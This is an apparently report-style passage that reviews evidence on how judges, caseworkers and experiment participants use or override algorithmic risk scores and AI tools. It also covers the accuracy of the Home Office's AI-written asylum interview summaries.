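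Seeing the assessment affected which people got cash bail but hardly affected how many did.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the assessment | Assessment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, all hearings | 25% | 26% | 36% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% | 100% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% | 0% |

The judge moved towards the tool, becoming harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. These shifts almost cancelled out, and accuracy did not improve. The tool alone did worse than the judge, and significantly worse for missed hearings and new violent crimes.

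Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it too did worse than the judge. They reported this in October 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the result is a weak guide to how a current model would do.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that algorithmic decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

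### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

The mid-Atlantic study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm, made a different comparison from the Dane County trial. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the tool's own recommendations, which were much stricter. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues asked whether the algorithm would have made better choices about whom to release if it had released the same share of defendants as the judge. The two results can both hold because a tool can rank defendants well and still have a badly placed cut-off.

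Angelova and colleagues dealt with selective labels much as Rambjer did in Sweden, by extending a trend across decision-makers who see similar people. The court assigns cases more or less at random among the judges covering a given time slot, and some judges release more defendants than others.

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 20% of those she releases miss court or are arrested again. To match her release rate, the algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores. No judge has released everyone in that group, but the researchers can see what happened as judges released larger shares of it.

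| | Share of the low-scoring group released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 85% | 15% |
| Judge B | 90% | 16% |
| Judge C | 95% | 17% |
| Extending the trend | 100% | 18% |

The algorithm's estimated misconduct rate is 18%, two percentage points better than the first judge's 20%. Overriding only to release more people does not make a judge look worse in this comparison, because the algorithm is set to release just as many people as she does.

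In the real data, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues (2025) report the same 90/10 split in the published version of the study.

These shares depend on extending the trend correctly. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. Drawing the trend in other ways gave similar results, as did counting only missed hearings or only new arrests. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use them to decide which judges to trust with overrides.

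### What the better judges did differently

The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court could not have identified the more skilled judges from their override rates. The two groups also had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations, though the more skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

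The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's release decisions from the facts available to both judge and algorithm. The skilled judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they drew on something useful outside those facts. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of theirs, so whatever else they considered made their decisions less accurate.

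Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings court staff had noted in the file. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants in other cases with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey, they attached far more importance than skilled judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and money.

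Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm omits, but nobody has shown that this would work. The skilled judges may have been better at recognising which defendants these facts mattered for, which a list of factors would not teach.

### Goals the score leaves out

By law, bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so a higher misconduct rate at the same release rate counts as worse judging. Sentencing has several aims, including punishment in proportion to the offender's blame, so a judge may have a good reason to reject an accurate prediction.

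In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and it wanted to free prison beds by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or other lighter sentences. The score predicted whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years. A ticked box on the sentencing form recommended one of these lighter sentences for the people with the lowest scores.

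A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) suggested that using an algorithm for pretrial detention could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. In Virginia, the recommendation influenced judges. According to Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, people who scored just low enough for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But sentences for higher-scoring people grew longer, so total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

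Leniency towards the young explains part of this. Age counts heavily in most risk scores. In Virginia, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier incarcerations added 9, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal non-profit. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how defendants under 23 would have fared, relative to older ones, if judges had always followed the recommendations.

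| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | As judges used the score | If judges had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The judges' discretion spared young defendants most of the increase. An evaluation that counted only new convictions would treat many of these overrides as mistakes, although the judges were following an established sentencing principle. However, the 2024 article finds that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall.

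The judges' other goals may explain why reoffending did not fall, but the score may also have added little to what judges already knew. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

Stevenson and Doleac think reluctance to jail young people probably influences bail judges too, whatever the law says. If so, some of the apparent errors in the mid-Atlantic city could be deliberate leniency. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed each age group separately, so leniency towards the young probably doesn't explain most of the judges' poor results.

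### A recommendation as protection from blame

Albright argues that a recommendation to release makes leniency less risky for a judge, because whoever wrote the recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome, such as a new violent crime.

In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge chooses the option with the lower expected loss for her. For release, that loss is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame that would follow. For money bail, it is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by how much the judge minds jailing someone. In an invented case, the chance of misconduct is 20% and the blame is 100 units, so the expected loss from release is 20. The chance of detention is 50% and the judge minds it by 30 units, so the expected loss from money bail is 15, and she chooses bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame to 60 units, the expected loss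 from release falls to 12 and she chooses release, although she has learned nothing new about the defendant.

A Kentucky law made it possible to test whether recommendations affect judges' decisions only because they convey predictions. Judges there could already hear whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but didn't change how risk was calculated. If so, judges' decisions should have stayed the same.

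Instead, judges released defendants without money bail more often in low- and moderate-risk cases. The rate had been 31%, and it rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. The new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already done in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she finds that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off. This was only about 5 or 6 percentage points, because few of these defendants had been getting lenient bail. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a score to know that these defendants were low risk.

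The Kentucky data show that the recommendation had an effect beyond that of the prediction, but they do not prove that blame was the reason. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. They also had to give a reason for an override, though a few words to a court officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. In a later summary, Albright refers more broadly to a change in the "cost of certain decisions", which would cover these explanations too.

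Other evidence makes the blame explanation more plausible. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. In Virginia, a separate score for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet average sentences fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges a "political shield" for leniency they already thought was right.

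Protection from blame can lead an official to follow a tool without trusting it. This may happen even when the tool is wrong, because a judge who would bear only part of the blame for a mistaken release has less reason to check for errors in the tool's recommendation.

### Overrides and race in Kentucky

Before the Kentucky law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants.

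The Intercept (2020) reported on a 2019 study with a similar finding. Stevenson told the publication that judges read the moderate label as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Albright's analysis points to a different main cause. When she allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants in their courts had followed the recommendation less often for everyone. The reason is unclear, but they may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection in more racially mixed counties.

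An agency that checks overrides for bias can find a racial gap across the agency that doesn't appear in any individual worker's record. In a hypothetical example, one office follows 80% of lenient recommendations and another follows 40%, and each treats Black and white clients identically. If most white clients use the first office and most Black clients use the second, the agency as a whole will follow lenient recommendations more often for white clients.

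In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect of the risk score on racial disparities. But disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges there were more lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score.

### How far judges resemble caseworkers

Like the mid-Atlantic judges, most of the Swedish caseworkers in Rambjer's study did worse than the algorithm. But judges and caseworkers work under different conditions, which affects how far the results from courts apply elsewhere.

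Judges have more status and independence than caseworkers. They don't need a manager's approval for an override, while Allegheny County's hotline requires a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Judges answer to voters or politicians instead. Kentucky elects its bail judges. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint a judge, and since 2009 it has formally considered how often the judge follows the sentencing guidelines.

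Judges do not always have to give fuller explanations than caseworkers. Virginia requires a written reason for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the risk score added diversion to the options the guidelines already permitted. A judge who ignored the recommendation and imposed the usual sentence was therefore still within the guidelines and did not have to give a reason. This may be one reason judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations.

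Bail decisions involve little of the argument between prosecution and defence that ought to expose a bad score. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders gave only perfunctory information. Kentucky judges decided within minutes, on a phone call with a court officer. In Virginia, nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, many of them negotiated, so a sentence that departed from the score may have been the prosecutor's choice as much as the judge's.

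Bail judges also have less time than many child-welfare staff, such as Allegheny's screeners, who could search the original records. The poor overrides in the mid-Atlantic city are therefore better evidence about officials who decide quickly from a single report than about officials who look into the case themselves.

Researchers can count errors in bail decisions because bail has a single legal aim. Hotline screeners and job-centre caseworkers usually have several legitimate aims, as Virginia's sentencing judges did, so evaluating their overrides by one later outcome will misclassify some sound ones as mistakes.

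## Experiments on whether reviewers correct an algorithm's errors

Researchers who study courts and agencies usually have to estimate which overrides were right. In an experiment, they can choose cases whose outcomes they already know or give people a deliberately biased tool. They can also decide at random who sees the tool. But experiments are less realistic, because most participants are not officials and nobody's income or liberty depends on their answers.

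### Lay people predicting defendants' risk

In an early experiment of this kind, Green and Chen (2019, *Disparate Interactions*) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants predicted the risk that defendants posed before trial and were paid in a way that rewarded truthful answers. Some also saw the prediction of an algorithm trained on historical records.

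Participants who saw the algorithm's predictions did worse than the algorithm alone. They could have matched it by copying its answer every time, so their departures from it made the predictions worse on balance. The same was true of most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

Participants also could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been. This is only indirect evidence on whether they could tell which individual predictions were wrong, but it suggests that a reviewer's confidence does not reliably indicate when an override is justified.

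Participants used the algorithm differently depending on the defendant's race. It led them to make higher risk predictions about Black defendants and lower ones about white defendants, a pattern that Green and Chen call "disparate interactions". This can happen even when the tool gives the same prediction for both defendants. Suppose a participant initially puts the risk at 40% for a Black defendant and a white defendant, and the tool then gives 50% for both. If she moves to 50% for the Black defendant but only to 42% for the white one, her predictions now differ by eight points, although her initial predictions were equal and so were the tool's.

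A risk score can also change how people act on a prediction. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that seeing a risk score made participants more risk-averse when deciding on government aid and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. An agency that checked only whether the score made its staff's predictions more accurate would miss this change.

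Both experiments used lay people and the simple risk models of the time. The 2019 experiment is also limited because it compared people who had the algorithm's advice with people who had none. Participants might have reacted the same way to a number from a human expert.

### A score that contradicts the personnel file

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) added that comparison with a human expert. In three experiments, Dutch participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 for expected performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation,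 so participants had to choose which source to follow.

In this design, automation bias means following a score more often when it comes from an algorithm than when the same score comes from human experts. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score by dropping the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
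| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The third is too large for that, and it is the opposite of what automation bias would produce, since civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the experts.

This test is narrower than the usual meaning of automation bias, because someone who defers too readily to both algorithms and experts would pass it. Participants deferred to neither, and about nine in ten overrode the score. But the experiment had no right answer, and the researchers had told all participants that the score was 95% accurate in predicting teachers' performance, which gave anyone who believed them a good reason to follow it. The experiments are strong evidence that people do not automatically obey a score when a written report beside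 it points the other way, but they cannot show that these people were correcting errors.

### A bias that did not replicate

The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to follow a low score more readily when it matched a negative stereotype. For a random half of the participants, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typically Dutch one. They limited this analysis to participants of Dutch descent.

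| Followed the low score | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among the public, 12.3% followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% against the Dutch one. The researchers count this as selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The difference is about 14 people, and it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on a two-sided test). Nearly all of it comes from participants who thought that experts had produced the score. With the algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point. The two gaps did not differ significantly, so the data do not show that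 algorithms reduce the bias, but they are very weak evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm in particular.

Civil servants did the opposite and were less likely to follow a low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. In support of this, civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms showed no clear distrust of the algorithm's score (6.9% followed it, while 8.8% followed the experts' score).

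The civil servants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially as the panel that surveyed them had links to the government. The experiment cannot separate these explanations or show how long any effect of the scandal lasted. If the researchers are right, publicity about a failure can change how officials treat a tool, but it seems to have made them warier of the algorithm in general. The experiment could not show whether they also got better at spotting bad scores.

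### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

In *'Just like I thought'*, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers on a task from police work. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the suspects. The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would normally favour. After a robbery, for instance, officers expect the suspects to drive off along a motorway. A mock AI system recommended either the expected place or the other one, with or without a short explanation.

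Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Recommendations that agreed with officers' professional judgment raised their trust by about 0.4 points (p = 0.003). Explanations had no statistically significant effect, though with 294 responses the study could have missed a small one. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it (p = 0.045).

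Officers trusted advice that contradicted their own judgment somewhat less, but they did not reject it. They rated their trust in it at nearly 5 out of 7 on average, well above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The crimes were invented and had no correct answer, so an officer who preferred the motorway might have been rightly using experience or wrongly ignoring a good prediction. The researchers point out that the same habit would protect the public from a faulty system but also lead officers to disregard a fair one.

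### A tool built to discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in which the researchers knew exactly how the tool was biased. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model did not use either characteristic.

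In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of these applicants. Some worked without AI, some with the fair model and some with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, and the researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

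The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women over otherwise similar men. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to favour men and to discriminate against Italians.

However, the tool seems to have influenced them only weakly. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. A weak influence can still change the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose professionals make 1,000 choices between a man and an equally good woman, and pick the woman 520 times without AI and 470 times with a biased tool. A net change of only 50 choices has turned a preference for women into a preference for men. An auditor might wrongly take the high override rate these reviewers would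 have as proof that they were a check on the bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic model more when its recommendations matched those preferences. This is weaker evidence of selective adherence than it sounds, because a manager who prefers men will agree more often with a tool that recommends men more often, even if she never looks at its recommendations. The professionals' stated preferences also affected their choices just as much when they had no AI.

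The pay rules may explain part of the main result. Most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did from their own choices, and they were not paid for being fair. A professional could have understood the warning and still chosen what paid more. In later interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer's interests and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

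HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. The researchers simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so favouring one race could not produce better hires. As the headline indicates, participants' choices reflected the bias in the recommendations.

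### When people and AI do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They use "human augmentation" to mean that a person does better with AI than without it, and "human–AI synergy" to mean that the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

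| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people in both tasks, but people using it outperformed both the AI alone and people alone only in the bird task. With the hotel reviews, the AI alone would have made 27 mistakes in 100 and people using it made 31, so their overrides added a net four errors.

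Across all the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation but no synergy. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review becomes less useful as the tool improves relative to the staff. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so agencies are now more likely to have tools that outperform their staff.

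That is not enough reason to remove the human. The experiments varied widely and measured only the kinds of performance each research team chose. An agency may also want an official who can hear an objection or notice that a case falls outside the rules.

The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. The combination of human and AI did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when participants chose from a fixed set of options. It did 0.19 standard deviations better when they created something, such as a text or an image, although this gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work the AI can fill in routine material while the person supplies the ideas and knowledge. The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* notes that only about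 10% of the results came from creation tasks. An official who reviews an AI-drafted refusal of benefits is both editing a text and choosing an outcome, so neither average applies directly.

### Tested remedies

**Deciding first.** One common proposal is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Psychologists call devices that force people to think before accepting advice cognitive forcing functions. These "can reduce overreliance on AI", according to the title of a 2021 experiment that *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites. However, the Douglas County meetings suggest that reviewers who have already made up their minds may explain away a correct warning.

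Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference to performance in the meta-analysis, and they did not noticeably raise police officers' trust. Explanations may work better when people also find out whether their own answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

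Where people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the algorithm together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people had both, the combination did 0.30 better, though the true difference could be zero. A plausible reason is that explanations help only people who have learned which ones to believe. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The published title is more cautious than that of an earlier version, which called learning "crucial".

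Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback, the kind caseworkers usually get, can hinder learning. An agency could train staff on closed cases instead, but only on those where it knows the right answer.

**Accountability.** De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people answer for their decisions reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends heavily on what people must answer for. Polish job-centre clerks were reluctant to take responsibility for changing a profile and left most profiles unchanged. Accountability is more likely to encourage checking if reviewers must justify agreeing with the tool as well as overriding it.

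**Warnings.** The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had been warned that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, and the students in Skitka's flight simulation had been warned that their monitoring aid could fail. The tools still misled both groups. Neither experiment had a group that used the same tool without a warning, so the warnings may have helped a little. But a general warning does not tell a reviewer which recommendation is wrong, and a reviewer who responds by trusting every recommendation less will reject good advice along with bad.

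**Financial incentives and accuracy feedback.** Relying too little on a tool can be just as hard to change as relying on it too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi in which lay participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. An algorithm's prediction did not significantly change their answers, even when they received feedback on its high accuracy or had a financial incentive to be right.

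### From a paid task to a caseworker's queue

Most of these experiments made checking unusually easy. The Dutch school-board participants saw the score and the contradicting evaluation side by side in one small table. A caseworker may have to open several databases to discover a contradiction, and automation bias includes failing to look for one. People who weigh conflicting evidence sensibly when they are shown it may still not search for it when they are tired.

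Experiments also have to make errors common enough to study. Berger and colleagues report that the typical study in the meta-analysis had one session of 30 cases with no practice. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, about three-quarters of participants in such a session would see no errors. Researchers therefore tend to use weaker tools or plant mistakes, and participants have no time to get used to a system that is nearly always right. Both Dutch research teams suspect that deference could grow with repeated use of a reliable tool, as it may have in aviation and health care.

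Heavy workloads probably make caseworkers less likely to correct an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on decision aids, and caseworkers often face both.

In other respects, caseworkers are better placed than online participants. They know the work, can phone someone, and have to deal with the consequences of a bad decision. Such knowledge probably helped Allegheny County's screeners compensate for scores that were too low. An experiment that gives everyone the same few facts removes most of the knowledge that makes a human reviewer useful. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but their sample mixed doctors, students and online workers doing very different tasks, so it is a poor test of what a caseworker's experience adds.

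The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying possible mistakes than for estimating how often an office makes them. The finding most likely to apply in real offices is that people reduce the accuracy of a tool that is better than they are, because it appears both in the pooled experiments and among real bail judges. The findings on race are less certain, since Green and Chen's participants treated Black and white defendants differently but the Dutch experiments gave conflicting results.

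Selten and colleagues recommend moving such experiments into the field, where police officers often work in small teams and have to decide quickly. A researcher could mix a few recommendations known to be wrong into the hundreds that an agency's staff handle in a normal month, and correct any mistakes before they reached a citizen.

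## AI-written summaries and draft decisions in asylum, benefits and safeguarding

The tools in most of those experiments gave people a score or recommended one of a few options. Several agencies now use language models to write draft decisions or summaries of the evidence for their officials. An official can override a draft decision, but a summary makes no recommendation, so oversight depends on the official noticing when it is wrong or incomplete.

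### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims after interviewing the claimant, and interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Since 27 April 2026, a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation has turned these transcripts into short summaries for caseworkers. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, was available to all these caseworkers by July 2025. They ask it about conditions in a claimant's country, and it finds and summarises the department's policy notes.

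*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind both tools. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. The error rates below are therefore evidence about the tool they measure, not about AI summaries in general.

Neither tool states an outcome, but some staff have also used language models to help write decisions. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, Tuckett (2026) found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. The department does not permit Copilot for this work, and managers said they had dealt with the cases. In the inspectors' 2025 survey, 38 of 252 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two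 approved ones when interviewing or making decisions. The number of refusals partly drafted with such tools is unknown.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office tested the summaries in two offices during 2024. Caseworkers with summaries logged their own times for 334 cases, and a comparison group without them did the same for 95. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. This implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Caseworkers who spent 49 minutes on a case were probably reading more than the summary, though they may have skimmed the transcript.

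Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed from the pilot the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot was a poor test of human review because caseworkers never saw the summaries that most needed correcting. A similar share of decisions passed a quality check with and without the tool, but caseworkers with the tool used only summaries that a specialist had approved.

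The quality comparison was also imprecise. The department checked only a sample of decisions, and its evaluation does not give the sample's size. Even if it had checked all 429 cases and about half had passed, a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance.

Critics and ministers both cite a figure that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. It seems to come from a survey that 26 people answered, so it represents about six people. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

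The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to search the transcript for anything they wanted to check. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are often poor judges of how a tool affects them.

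The pilot of the policy search tool reported a larger time saving, 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers still had to open the full policy note, and the designers limited the tool's functions to discourage over-reliance. Tuckett's inspectors later found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability varied.

### The 203 summaries checked after the launch

Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries from live cases. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 passed and 45 failed, based on the department's replies to freedom-of-information requests. The replies give no result for the other 19. Overall, 22% of the summaries failed, or 24% of those with a known result.

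The experts also examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 failed. The campaigners, quoted in Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, treat these 30 as 15% of the original sample. The overall failure rate depends on how the experts chose the 56, which is unclear.

| Possible reading of the second stage | Failures | Share of the 203 |
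|---|---|---|
| It rechecked all 45 failures and 11 other summaries, and its verdict was final | 30 | 15% |
| It did not change the first verdicts | 45 | 22% |
| It examined only summaries that had passed the first stage | 75 | 37% |

All three figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the two sets of checks may have used different standards. In the pilot, specialists could reject a summary for missing information. Illingworth reports that under the later rules, a summary cannot fail for omitting key facts, though Open Rights Group says the exact test for a failure is unclear. If Illingworth is right, the live failure rate excludes one of the most serious kinds of error. Suppose a claimant describes two arrests and an otherwise accurate summary mentions only one. A caseworker who relies on it may conclude that the claimant faces little danger.

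The campaigners calculate that the experts checked only 0.3% of summaries, based on an estimated 70,000 cases over the period. That estimate looks too high, because fewer than 50,000 cases were awaiting an initial decision in November 2025. If caseworkers had used 20,000 summaries, the share would be about 1%. A random sample of 203 is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, but it cannot protect individual claimants, because nearly all summaries reach a caseworker without an expert's check.

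Caseworkers can report problems to a feedback inbox, which Illingworth found had received seven reports. If 15% of 20,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers could have reported about 3,000. They may have spotted many of these and used the transcript instead without reporting them. The department therefore can't use the inbox to count the errors caseworkers catch, and can learn very little from it about how often the tool fails.

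### Whether caseworkers have to read the transcript

In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister, Alex Norris, replied that caseworkers must read "all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant" before deciding. That evidence includes the transcript. His written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), did not describe any screening of the summaries.

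By contrast, Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, state that caseworkers do not have to check the tool's output against the original material. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker may have a duty to read the whole file without having to compare the summary with it line by line. The department's quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim, which is different from assessing whether the summary was right.

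Illingworth goes further and describes the summary as what the decision maker "actually reads", but no published evidence shows how many caseworkers skip the transcript. Many caseworkers also know the case from interviewing the claimant. In the inspectors' survey, 73% said their office always or often had the same official interview the claimant and decide the claim. For that official, the summary is a reminder, and a false statement in it may conflict with what she remembers, but someone who takes over a colleague's case has only the file.

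Even before the summaries were introduced, caseworkers had reasons to read quickly and worked in the conditions in which Lipsky expected rubber-stamping. In the survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. Staff were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months in the job, and 44% of those surveyed had received no mentoring.

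Inspection findings suggest that the tool should be compared with real caseworkers rather than an ideal reader. In the year to October 2025, before the summaries went into general use, inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. The Home Office put the figure at 62%. Inspectors found cases in which caseworkers working without summaries had recorded or assessed relevant facts poorly. A tool that leaves out some facts might still draw attention to others that a hurried caseworker would have missed. A larger trial with unscreened summaries could show which effect is greater.

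The promised speed is also unproven. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions fell by about 42% after April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, while the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures do not support the claim that the tool has sped up the system as a whole, but they do not show that it slowed anyone down either, because staff numbers and the mix of cases may have changed too.

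### What claimants can see

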